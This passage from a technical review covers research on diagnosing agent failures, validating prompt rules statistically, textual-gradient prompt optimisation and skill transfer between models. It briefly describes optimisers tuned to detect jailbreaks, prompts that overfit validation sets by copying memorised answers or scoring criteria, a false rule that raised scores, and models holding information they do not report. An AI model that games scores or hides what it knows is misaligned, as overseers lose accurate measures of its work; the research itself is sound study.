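ALFAgent's runs gave away the injected error in a second way, because the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped there. Small models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning for the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points, so they had probably relied on the content of the runs. A high score from a model trained on a benchmark with this kind of giveaway is weak evidence that the model can diagnose errors.

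Natural failures offer fewer of these shortcuts. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected and natural errors, another single-step word classifier found 66% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%, respectively. Duan and colleagues' trained method, which also relies on wording, found the step in 91% of Who&When Pro's text runs and 27% of TraceElephant's. It had far fewer training examples from TraceElephant, which explains some of the drop. The teachers in the methods described earlier read students' real mistakes, so scores on natural failures are the better guide to their accuracy.

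### Can a failure have several causes?

All of these scores count only one diagnosis of each failure as correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several correct diagnoses. If a team of agents wrote code when it could have searched the web, one analyst may blame the decision to write code, while another accepts that decision and blames a bug. A benchmark with a single label for each failure marks one of them wrong.

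Three experts who independently reviewed 289 failed runs often disagreed about which steps were faulty. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as faulty, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one.

In and colleagues then ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model picked them as the cause of the failure, and compared that ranking with the experts'. A perfect match scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are.

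Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of Who&When's labels and considered 14 of them uncertain. Some runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error. In others, two agents shared the blame, or the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched only 7% of the uncertain labels but 53% of the others. The uncertain labels therefore lowered its measured accuracy, but it still missed almost half of the clear cases. A score of 0.44 on long runs also leaves much room for real mistakes. Disagreement between experts doesn't mean that each of them is right, since one may have overlooked something.

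The same experiment gives another reason not to trust a diagnosis just because it is well explained. GPT-5.1 graded how well each model's reasoning matched the experts'. On short runs, o3-mini ranked the steps only slightly better than chance (0.39 against 0.31), but its reasoning received an average of 7.4 out of 10. GPT-4.1 ranked the steps far better, at 0.68, but its reasoning scored only slightly higher, at 7.8.

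### Testing a diagnosis by changing the step

A diagnosis can be tested, because if a particular instruction caused the failure, replacing it should help. *DoVer* automates this test for teams of agents. It splits a failed run into attempts and asks a model to diagnose each one. It then rewrites the suspect instruction or plan, keeps everything before that point, and runs the rest again three times.

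Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three new runs succeed. They count it as refuted if the agents carry out the change in at least two runs but make little or no progress. If the agents don't carry out the change, the test is usually inconclusive.

In 234 tests of GPT-4o's diagnoses on web research and similar tasks, this procedure validated the diagnosis in 49 and refuted it in 46. In another 16, the change brought the agents closer to the answer without solving the task. The other 123, more than half, were inconclusive. One diagnosis led to an instruction to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent had no tool to do this. After the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the system solved three tasks on which the tests had been inconclusive.

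Rerunning a failed task with a new instruction based on the diagnosis avoids arguments over which error to label as the cause, because two different changes can repair the same run. But a successful rerun doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. The new instruction may have bypassed the error or supplied useful advice unrelated to it, and even wrong feedback can raise scores. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a fair comparison needs reruns from the same point with nothing changed.

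Rerunning is less useful for finding the step that caused the failure, and on TraceElephant it raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Access to a working environment seems to help more when the question is broad. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, GPT-5.2 Codex could run code and tests while deciding whether a failure on a programming benchmark was the agent's fault or a defect in the task. Its agreement with people was about 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 between people.

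### Information the model doesn't report

Low scores could mean that a model lacks the information needed for a diagnosis, or that it has the information but doesn't use it in its answer. Zheng and colleagues tested these explanations in October 2026 on seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. As a model processes a log, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a *probe*, a linear classifier, to identify the faulty step from these activations.

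The probes did much better than the models' own answers. With the best of three prompts, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model found the step in 14% of the short runs. The probe found it in 48%, close to what GPT-5.6 Sol achieved by answering directly. On long runs, the Qwen model found the step in 7% and the probe in 29%.

The researchers then tried to get this information into the answer with a method they call *grafting*. Some of the network's attention heads tend to focus on the faulty step, while others have more influence on which step number the model writes. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and steers the second group towards the step with the most votes. It raised the Qwen model's accuracy on short runs to 30%, and it needs no answer key for the new run.

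Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between what models know and what they say, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They trained the probe on labelled failures from the same benchmark and used labels to choose the attention heads, while the prompted models had no such training. A probe can learn what faulty steps usually look like, much as Xu and Gao's word classifier did, even if the model never identified the error. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer. Neither result shows whether much larger models have the same gap, and a developer who can reach a teacher only through a text interface couldn't use either method.

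### Rules based on uncertain diagnoses

A teacher will therefore often misidentify the step that caused the failure in a long agent run. This should happen less often with the short maths and classification tasks in the previous section, where the teacher has the right answer and only a few lines of working to examine.

A teacher that blames the wrong step can still write a useful rule, because the rule mainly has to address the right type of error. On AgentErrata, AgentScope identified the right type more often than the right step. Reading many failures together also helps. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, the resulting rules will have little in common, so a method that keeps only recurring lessons will drop most of them.

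A diagnosing model's mistakes are more dangerous when they are consistent. Models found late errors in Magentic-One far more often than early ones. Similarly, Bi and colleagues noticed that when GPT-5.1 disagreed with Who&When's labels, it often blamed a later check or the submission of the answer instead of the original mistake. A teacher model with this bias might keep writing "check the answer before submitting it" for an agent that needs a better plan. That rule could catch a few errors, which would make the diagnosis look correct. There are also failures that a rule can't fix, such as that of the browsing agent that lacked a scrolling tool.

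Diagnosis can still be worth the effort. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, which finds the faulty part of an automated workflow, names the cause and chooses a repair to match. It repaired 71.3% of failures and outperformed every other repair method tested. But FlowFixer also runs the repaired workflow to see whether the repair works, so a wrong diagnosis mostly wastes time. A method that puts untested rules straight into the student's prompt lacks this check.

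## Testing the rules and finding where the gain comes from

The basic test of a rule is to run the student on the same validation cases with and without the rule added to its old prompt, and to keep the rule if it raises the score. Using the same cases lets the developer see which answers changed. Concept Distillation's optional trial on similar questions is a small version of this test. Developers can easily overestimate how much the rule helps or misjudge why it helps.

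### Twelve answers fixed, five broken

Suppose the student gets 30 of 50 validation cases right with its old prompt. With the new rule, it corrects 12 of its 20 wrong answers but misses 5 of the 30 it had gotten right. Its score rises from 30 to 37, or from 60% to 74%.

The 33 cases that came out the same both times give no evidence about which prompt is better. All of the evidence is in the 17 that changed. If the rule made no real difference, each of those would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, works out how often 17 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5:

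p = 2 × [C(17,12) + C(17,13) + … + C(17,17)] / 2¹⁷ = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

Here C(17,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 of the 17 cases, and the 2 in front counts splits in both directions. A useless rule would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in seven, while researchers usually want a p below 0.05. The rule may still help, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 30. If the same proportions held on 100 cases, with 24 answers fixed and 10 broken, p would be about 0.02.

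A higher score can be a good enough reason to keep a rule that fails the test, even if it isn't good evidence that the rule works. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, requiring a significant McNemar result gave up most of the available gain. The final prompts scored 7 to 12 points lower than when the researchers kept whichever prompt did better. Small validation sets make the test very strict. With 16 cases, a rule that fixes four answers and breaks none gains 25 points but still fails even the one-sided version of the test (p = 0.06).

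### Picking the best of many

*Prompt optimisation*, the automatic search for a prompt that raises a model's score, usually tests many candidates. Suppose a teacher writes ten rules that have no real effect, and each changes 17 of the 50 answers at random. Each rule has a 7% chance of fixing 12 or more of those 17 answers. If the rules' results are independent, the chance that at least one rule does this is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

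The size of the best apparent gain is also predictable. For *k* useless candidates tested on *n* cases, it is on average about

best gain ≈ κ × σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the change per case (counting +1 for a fixed answer, −1 for a broken one and 0 for no change), and κ is the average highest value among *k* random draws from a standard bell curve. With ten candidates κ is 1.54, and in this example σ is 0.58, so the best of ten useless rules should appear to gain about 13 points. The 14-point rule now looks unremarkable. Real candidates tend to resemble one another, which makes the effect somewhat smaller.

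The candidate with the highest score probably got it partly by luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, and it can occur without any training on the validation cases. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from using the same data to choose a prompt and to report how good it is.

The curse can be larger than the real gain. When Hu and Tang reused the same 16 cases in every round, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those cases than on 600 fresh ones. With 256 cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, an optimiser in which one model reads another's failures and rewrites its prompt. Qwen3.8-27B wrote for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an already optimised prompt and using 16 validation cases. The validation score rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the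 real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

The remedy is to measure the gain on a third set of cases that wasn't used to write or choose the rules. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 such cases removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, so measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred cases.

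Instructions written by a stronger teacher can raise a student's validation score and still lower its test score. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B as students. One of their optimisers, SkillOpt, edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, SkillOpt raised Qwen's score by 15.6 points on 100 validation cases but lowered it by 3.2 points on 500 test cases. DeepSeek gained 0.8 points in validation and lost 6.2 on the test. DeepSeek's new instructions favoured full phrases and qualifiers, so it would answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the answer key had only "8,211".

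### Written criticism as a gradient

A teacher's criticism should produce better candidates than random rewording, and the best-known explanation compares the criticism to a gradient. In ordinary training, a gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how a small change in that weight would change the model's error. Training then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called ProTeGi, which treats a written criticism of a prompt as a direction in which to change it.

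ProTeGi runs the current prompt on 64 examples and shows the model the resulting errors in groups of four. For each group, the model gives four reasons why the prompt could have caused the errors, then rewrites the prompt to deal with each reason. It also paraphrases the rewrites to get more candidates. ProTeGi keeps the four most promising prompts and repeats the process with those.

Testing every candidate on every case would take a lot of computation, so ProTeGi gives more tests to prompts that have scored well so far or have had few tests. On a task of spotting *jailbreaks*, messages meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards, this produced a final score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 when the same number of tests was divided equally.

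Across four classification tasks, ProTeGi beat the starting prompt by an average of 15.3% and paraphrasing without criticism by 3.9%. Scores peaked after about three rounds. The researchers reported the best test score among the final candidates, so the winner's curse affects these figures too.

The criticism could also be misleading. In one case, the model failed to flag a request for child grooming techniques as a jailbreak. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, so the new prompt asked the model to detect messages about child grooming, which is a different task. Only the scoring step could reject such a prompt.

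Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, took the comparison further. When a calculation has several stages, the chain rule of calculus finds the effect of an early stage on the final error by multiplying the effects along the way:

∂error/∂prompt = ∂error/∂answer × ∂answer/∂prompt

TextGrad replaces each factor in the chain rule with a question to a model. The first question is how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. The second is how the prompt should change to produce such an answer. Instead of multiplying factors, TextGrad includes the reply to the first question in the second. A final model call edits the prompt.

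In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o was the teacher and GPT-3.5 Turbo the student. The system went through 12 rounds of three examples each and adopted a new prompt only if it did better on a validation set. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words and from 72.9% to 81.1% on the school maths problems of GSM8K. However, the final GSM8K prompt consists of advice such as restating the problem, breaking it into steps and rechecking the calculations, which GPT-4o could have written without seeing any of the student's mistakes.

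### Does the teacher need the real mistakes?

In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4 as the teacher and two weaker models as students. For one student, Llama-2-70B, they replaced the real mistakes with made-up ones by flipping its answers. The resulting prompts were about as good as those based on real mistakes on three of four tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth. GPT-4 also gave similar feedback whichever errors it was given, which suggests that the feedback relied on its prior assumptions about the task.

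*Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared teachers given only earlier prompts and their scores with teachers also given written reflections on past failures. Adding the reflections lowered accuracy in all 15 comparisons, though only by 0.1 to 2 points.

In December 2025, Melcer, Chen and colleagues published the most thorough test, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, which checked two predictions of the gradient comparison. If written criticism worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should teach the model the wrong lessons, and training for a long time on a few questions should cause *overfitting*, in which a model keeps improving on the training questions but not on new ones.

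The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout and three datasets. GPQA Diamond has 198 expert-level science questions, Web of Lies has logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, and Multistep Arithmetic has problems with invented operators. For each, they used 30 training questions and 50 validation questions. A run lasted ten rounds of three questions. In *unvalidated* runs, each new prompt always replaced the old one. In *validated* runs, the model wrote three new prompts per round, and the best replaced the old prompt only if it scored higher on the validation set. The researchers ran 30 unvalidated trials for each condition but only 5 validated ones, because the validated runs used far more tokens.

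The researchers made the training answers wrong by using the next option in the science questions, a random answer in the puzzles, and the true number plus a random amount in the arithmetic. This did not significantly lower test scores on any dataset. Removing the answers did lower scores on Web of Lies in the unvalidated runs. A wrong answer key was better there than no key, possibly because it can still show what kind of answer the task expects.

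The value of this null result depends on the test's *statistical power*, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For a large drop of 0.8 standard deviations, the power was 0.79 in each unvalidated comparison but only 0.12 in each validated one. With four comparisons per dataset, the chance of detecting at least one such drop was 0.96. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong training answers did no large and general harm. It could easily have missed a small effect, and the validated runs alone provide almost no evidence on whether wrong answers did harm.

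The validated runs still used correct answers to choose between prompts. When the researchers made the validation answers wrong too, scores on Multistep Arithmetic fell (p = 0.024). This result is exploratory and comes from only a few trials, but it makes sense that wrong answers would do more harm when they are used to choose the prompt.

To test for overfitting, they trained for 100 rounds on the same 30 questions, with five trials per dataset. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. The model also didn't learn the wrong answers it saw repeatedly. Their explanation is that this kind of optimisation mostly finds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit a length limit, and rarely uses anything from a particular question.

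An optimiser can copy details of its training problems into the prompt. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), some edits added memorised answers, and only testing on held-out tasks exposed them. The instructions that SkillOpt wrote for DeepSeek on maths problems included an identity about regular octahedra, which apparently came from one training problem.

The feedback had some value in Melcer and colleagues' experiments. Asking Claude to improve the prompt without any examples helped on two of the datasets, but prompts based on feedback did better still on Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic. Validation had no clear benefit in the main comparison. In a larger follow-up on Web of Lies, choosing among five new prompts per round beat accepting each new one automatically, but testing a single new prompt did not. In that test, validation helped more by giving the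 model extra chances to write a good prompt than by rejecting bad ones.

The main limitation for our subject is that Claude was both optimiser and target, so it couldn't supply knowledge it lacked, whereas a stronger teacher might. GPT-4's success with made-up mistakes suggests that the finding isn't limited to a model criticising itself, though this evidence comes from much older models and a few reasoning and language tasks. The answer key should matter most when it contains something neither model knows. In Concept Distillation's database project, for example, the teacher would probably have learned the wrong convention about first names if the queries in the answer key had been wrong.

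### A false rule that raised accuracy

In further trials, Melcer and colleagues added a critic, also Claude, that graded the student's answers out of 100 and explained the grade. The researchers used the answer key to improve the critic's prompt, but the student's prompt changed only in response to what the critic wrote. One trial produced a particularly good prompt for Web of Lies, and the researchers traced how it came about.

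A Web of Lies puzzle gives a set of claims about who is lying and asks whether each of three people tells the truth. Occasionally the right answer for someone is "unknown", because the claims don't settle it. In one batch, the student answered "unknown" every time. The critic gave one of these answers zero and wrote that all three people, Raymond, Murphy and Sima, told the truth, which was wrong because the answer for one of them was impossible to determine.

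Claude next turned the critic's comments into feedback on the batch. It correctly observed that the student gave up too soon, but added that such puzzles are designed to have definite answers. The next prompt included this claim as a rule. Two rounds later, the prompt contained a stronger version, that the puzzles ALWAYS have definitive answers and that any temptation to conclude "unknown" is a signal to dig deeper. The researchers tested each of the prompt's eight sections alone, then removed them one at a time. The section with this rule clearly affected accuracy.

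A false rule can help because "unknown" is rarely the right answer. Suppose there are 100 simplified puzzles, each about one person, and the correct answer to 10 of them is "unknown". The student answers "unknown" on 40 puzzles, including all 10 of those. If a rule bans that answer, the student loses 10 correct answers but has to attempt the other 30 puzzles. If it solves half of them, it gains 15 points, for a net gain of 5. If the correct answer were "unknown" for 50 of the 100 puzzles, the same rule would sharply lower the student's score.

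Feedback that came straight from the answer key had to account for puzzles whose answer was "unknown", so the resulting rules were softer and more accurate, such as trying several approaches before giving up. The student often followed these rules only partly, gave up early and scored lower. In this case, selecting prompts by score would favour the false rule over the more accurate one.

A better score shows only that the student did better on those cases with that text in its prompt. The text may still be false, and the teacher may have missed the cause of the failures. Here the diagnosis was half right, because the student did give up too easily, but the claim about the puzzles was wrong. Both parts lead to the same instruction to keep trying, so the overall score can't show which part is right. A bigger validation set wouldn't help if "unknown" were just as rare in it, because the false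 rule would get the same high score with a smaller margin of error.

To test the diagnosis, a developer needs cases where the results should differ depending on whether it is true. In this example, those are the puzzles whose right answer is "unknown". A student that has only become more persistent should still get many of them right, while one that treats every puzzle as having a definite answer should get them wrong. The developer can also compare the rule with a placebo prompt of the same length to see whether the rule's content matters.

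### Reading the changed answers

A developer can also learn a lot by reading the answers that changed. Giummarra and colleagues did this after GEPA, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher, raised DeepSeek's accuracy on 250 competition maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt fixed 18 answers and broke 4 (exact McNemar p of about 0.004). This is much stronger evidence than the 12 fixed and 5 broken in the earlier example, and the problems were not used to choose the prompt.

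The researchers found no case among the 18 where the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematical reasoning. In 12 of them, DeepSeek had originally used up its limit of 4,096 tokens without giving a final answer, and the researchers couldn't inspect the reasoning behind those missing answers. The prompt told it to output only the answer, in the required box. In the other six, DeepSeek had originally found the right value but written it in a form the scoring program didn't accept, such as 106 instead of 106°.

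This improvement is still useful, since nobody can use a correct answer that never appears. But the format rules might not help with a different scoring program, and giving DeepSeek a higher token limit might produce much of the same gain without any rules.

Patterns across many prompts are weaker evidence. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compared edits made by several optimisers and found that instructions to work step by step were associated with better results on logic tasks. Edits that made a prompt more complex were associated with worse results in maths and on questions requiring several facts. The analysis was observational, so other differences between the prompts could explain some of these associations.

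### What room for improvement does the student need?

Rules can raise a score only if the student could have done better with different text in its prompt. Giummarra and colleagues call this room *headroom*:

headroom = best score that any prompt could produce − current score

Nobody can directly measure how much a better prompt could improve the score, because nobody knows the best possible prompt. Finding a better one proves only that at least that much improvement was possible. Several failed attempts suggest that little is possible. On HotpotQA, a handwritten prompt scored about 2 points lower than a single-line instruction with both students. GEPA ran 1,220 tests for Qwen and then returned the single line unchanged.

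In *Compile as Hypothesis* (November 2026), Yang and Li reported similar results for qwen3.8-flash, a strong reasoning model. None of four kinds of optimiser produced a gain they could distinguish from zero. On a financial analysis task, GEPA raised the score by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. One method that began with preset rules about the model's supposed weaknesses lowered the score from about 0.67 to below 0.15 in three runs. The model already solved all 60 problems in a set of competition maths problems, so no rule could have raised its score there.

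Most of these comparisons used only 20 test cases by default, so they could have missed modest gains. Strong models also sometimes have room to improve. On the same financial task, GEPA raised gpt-6's score from 0.70 to 0.84. About 0.035 of that gain came from a section of the prompt that reproduced the scoring criteria, which GEPA had inferred from its feedback. The rest seems to have come from clearer task instructions.

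Yang and Li distinguish failures in which the student model lacks knowledge, lacks space to answer, or misunderstands the instructions or the required format. They conclude that better prompts help only with misunderstandings. When they limited the model to 150 tokens, every method scored about 0.15. On 30 very hard exam questions, each method got only two or three right, even after GEPA had written rules about chemical notation and physics.

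For knowledge, though, their conclusion is too broad. A teacher can put a missing fact into the prompt, and this helps when many cases depend on the same few facts, as with the database conventions. It helps much less on an exam where almost every question needs a different fact.

Written rules therefore suit a student that fails often, for a few recurring reasons, and can do the task once someone explains how. The last condition is the easiest to overlook, but testing it takes fairly little work. A developer can write a rule by hand for one common type of failure and try it on a few dozen new cases. The model in TRAN's hashtag experiment would have passed this test, because it did well once it had the correct rule. If a student still fails with the right method in its prompt, a teacher's rules probably won't help it either.

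## Rules for agents, written by comparing a strong run with a weak one

A teacher (the stronger model) that reads only a student's long failed run often blames the wrong step, even when it has the right answer. But the teacher can often do the task itself. If it succeeds with the same tools and instructions, its run shows one procedure that works, and the teacher can look for what the student did differently.

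*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to *skills*. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent opens when a task calls for it. People increasingly write and test skills with the strongest models. Lan and colleagues suspect that a strong model fills in steps the skill leaves out, such as inspecting a workbook before editing it and checking the result afterwards. A weaker model with the same skill skips those steps and fails. The method rewrites the skill to spell out the missing steps and leaves both models unchanged.

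### From two runs to an edited skill

The teacher attempts each of 20 training tasks up to five times, using the original skill. The student then attempts only the tasks the teacher solved, because the others provide no working procedure to compare with.

Two models can carry out the same step with different commands and describe it in different words, so the raw logs are hard to compare. The teacher therefore rewrites both runs as lists of steps. It gives each step one of six roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other), a short tag for the specific action, and evidence copied from the log. The teacher rewrites both runs together so that equivalent steps get the same tag.

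A program then lines up the two lists, keeping each in order, and adds up the differences. A pair of steps costs 0 if role and tag both match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the tag matches and 1 if neither does. A step with no partner costs 1. The cost of the cheapest alignment is the *graph edit distance* (GED). If the teacher's run has *m* steps, the student's has *n*, and an alignment A contains |A| pairs, then

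GED = the minimum, over all alignments A, of [cost of the pairs in A + (*m* − |A|) + (*n* − |A|)]

normalised GED = GED / (*m* + *n*)

In the paper's example, both runs have five steps and the minimum alignment distance is 4.0, so the normalised distance is 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40. No pair adds more than 1 to the alignment distance, so the minimum never exceeds the number of steps in the longer run. Two runs of equal length therefore have a normalised distance of at most 0.50 (here, 5 / 10), although Lan and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.40 means that these two runs had very little in common.

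The teacher acts as a *diagnoser* to work out what to change, which the distance doesn't show. The teacher sorts the differences into five types, each with its usual fix.

| What differs in the student's run | Usual repair to the skill |
|---|---|
| A step is missing | Require the step and state when it counts as complete |
| A step is present but done less well | Clearer guidance, a ban, a new required step or an order to stop, depending on the cause |
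| An extra step fails | Forbid it |
| The same steps come in a different order | Reorder the instructions |
| The student didn't open a skill the teacher used | Rewrite the description that tells agents when to open it |

The diagnoser groups similar differences across tasks. A difference qualifies for repair if it appears in at least one failed task, or in at least two tasks that the student passed. The teacher then acts as a *patcher* and makes all the edits to the skill in one pass. The student retries the training tasks with the new version, and the cycle can repeat for up to six rounds of edits. The final skill is whichever version, including the original, has the highest pass rate on 30 validation tasks.

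From the second round on, the diagnoser also checks whether its earlier edits worked. If a weakness still causes as many failures as before, the diagnoser must replace the instruction with a different kind instead of just adding more guidance. If the failures have increased, it must first undo or narrow the earlier edit.

One of its reports covers the student gpt-4.1-mini, which an earlier edit had pushed to recalculate a workbook after changing it. The student now did so, but often stopped once the recalculation ran without errors or the file existed. In one task it checked cells in row 4 when the results were in row 3. The teacher had reopened the saved files and read the relevant cells. The diagnoser found this weakness in the student in seven failed tasks and asked for a compulsory checklist that would make it reopen the file and read the cells named in the task, several of the edited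 rows, and one row that should not have changed.

A difference between two runs isn't necessarily the reason one of them failed, since there may be several good ways to do a task. Unlike DoVer, the method never changes one step alone and reruns the task. It relies on the same difference appearing in several tasks and on the validation score, which a single task can change by 3.3 points.

### How much of the gap closes?

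In the main experiments, gpt-5.4 taught gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-4.1-mini. The test tasks were 200 requests to edit workbooks (SpreadsheetBench), 70 questions about historical US Treasury bulletins (OfficeQA) and 150 data-analysis questions (DABench). In two further experiments, Qwen3.5-122B taught much smaller Qwen models. Lan and colleagues compared their method with the method in *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026), which learns only from the student's failures. The table gives the percentage of test tasks passed.

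| Student and benchmark | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Skill Transfer | Teacher, original skill | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini, SpreadsheetBench | 15.5 | 25.5 | 36.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 | 55% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, SpreadsheetBench | 48.0 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 67.5 | 43% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, OfficeQA | 17.1 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 18.6 | 57.1 | 21% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, OfficeQA | 21.4 | 14.3 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 57.1 | 37% |
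| gpt-4.1-mini, DABench | 74.7 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 69% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, DABench | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SpreadsheetBench | 22.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 26.0 | 59.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, DABench | 19.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 | 22% |

The last column shows the percentage of the original gap between student and teacher that the adapted skill closed. On SpreadsheetBench, gpt-4.1-mini scored 25.5 with the original skill, 42 points below the teacher's 67.5. The adapted skill raised its score by 23 points to 48.5, closing 55% of the gap (23 / 42).

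That share depends heavily on the starting point. In six of the eight rows, the student did worse with the original skill than with no skill, so part of the gain only undoes that damage. On SpreadsheetBench, gpt-5.4-mini closed 43% of the gap measured from its score with the original skill, but only 18% measured from its score with no skill. On OfficeQA, gpt-4.1-mini scored more than twice what it had with the original skill, but answered only one more question correctly than it had with no skill. The Qwen students beat their no-skill scores by 4.0 and 2.7 points, or eight tasks out of 200 and four out of 150. These smaller gains over no skill are the relevant ones for a developer who hasn't yet given a small model any skill.

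Some of the harm may come from rules that are too absolute. The SpreadsheetBench experiments started from Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill, which has a rule to always use formulas and never paste in values calculated in Python. The version adapted for gpt-5.4-mini allows fixed values when the user asks for them.

Copying the teacher's procedure more closely didn't reliably help either. In four of the six rows where the original skill did harm, it also brought the student's steps closer to the teacher's. For gpt-5.4-mini on SpreadsheetBench, the normalised distance fell from 0.227 to 0.111 while the pass rate fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. Skill Transfer produced the smallest distance in seven of the eight rows, and Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works by closing procedural gaps. That evidence is weak, because students sometimes did worse after moving closer to the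 teacher.

### The teacher improves too

The adapted skills also helped gpt-5.4 itself. Its SpreadsheetBench score rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the skill written for gpt-4.1-mini, and to 81.3% with the one written for gpt-5.4-mini. Lan and colleagues suggest that a strong model performs the extra steps only some of the time, so a reminder helps it too.

When the teacher and the student both use the adapted skill, gpt-4.1-mini is 28 points behind the teacher, down from 42, while the gap for gpt-5.4-mini grows slightly, from 28 points to about 30. Both students improve, but the teacher's advantage shrinks only over gpt-4.1-mini, which matters to a developer deciding whether the stronger model is worth its price.

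The teacher could also have improved because the skill had picked up conventions specific to the benchmark. The version for gpt-5.4-mini includes advice on adding up codes such as A2, B1 and F3 by letter, and on leaving any sheet named "Desired Results" unchanged. Such rules could help with unseen SpreadsheetBench tasks but be of little use in most offices.

A test on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, suggests that the skills contain more than that. The agents used the skills adapted on SpreadsheetBench and had to write each answer into a spreadsheet cell. Across 250 questions, gpt-4.1-mini scored 69.2% with the adapted skill and 44.4% with the original. The score of gpt-5.4-mini rose from 75.6% to 77.6%, a gain of five questions. Lan and colleagues compared the adapted skill only with the original one, so here too some of the gain may come from removing harm that the original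 skill did.

### Does the teacher's own run help?

EvoSkill diagnoses an agent's failures without a reference run. One agent attempts the tasks. A second reads its failures alongside the right answers and a log of earlier proposals, then suggests a new skill or a change to an existing one. A third writes the skill. The system keeps the few versions that score best in validation. Alzubi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for all three roles, so the diagnosis did not come from a stronger model.

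On OfficeQA, the best single run of EvoSkill raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.8%, and merging the skills from several runs raised it to about 68%. On SealQA, a set of questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, EvoSkill raised accuracy from 26.6% to 38.7%. One skill it wrote for SealQA required the agent to consider every meaning of an ambiguous term and to check at least three sources before answering. Alzubi and colleagues evaluated each OfficeQA configuration only once and used 17 validation questions to choose among versions, so the differences between configurations may be noise.

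In the comparison by Lan and colleagues, Skill Transfer beat EvoSkill in seven of the eight rows and tied in the other. Four of those wins were by three tasks or fewer. The other three were much larger, at 9 to 12 points, and all involved the students that were furthest behind. Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to the reference run, and say that EvoSkill adds generic advice because it lacks one. But the methods differ in many other ways, so a cleaner test would be to run Skill Transfer without the teacher's runs.

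*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a stronger model's run isn't needed. One model attempts the tasks, analyses its failures and successes separately, and proposes an edit to the skill from each run it can explain. It then merges all the edits at once, favouring those that recur. When analysing a failure, it can open the files, compare them with the right answer and test a fix.

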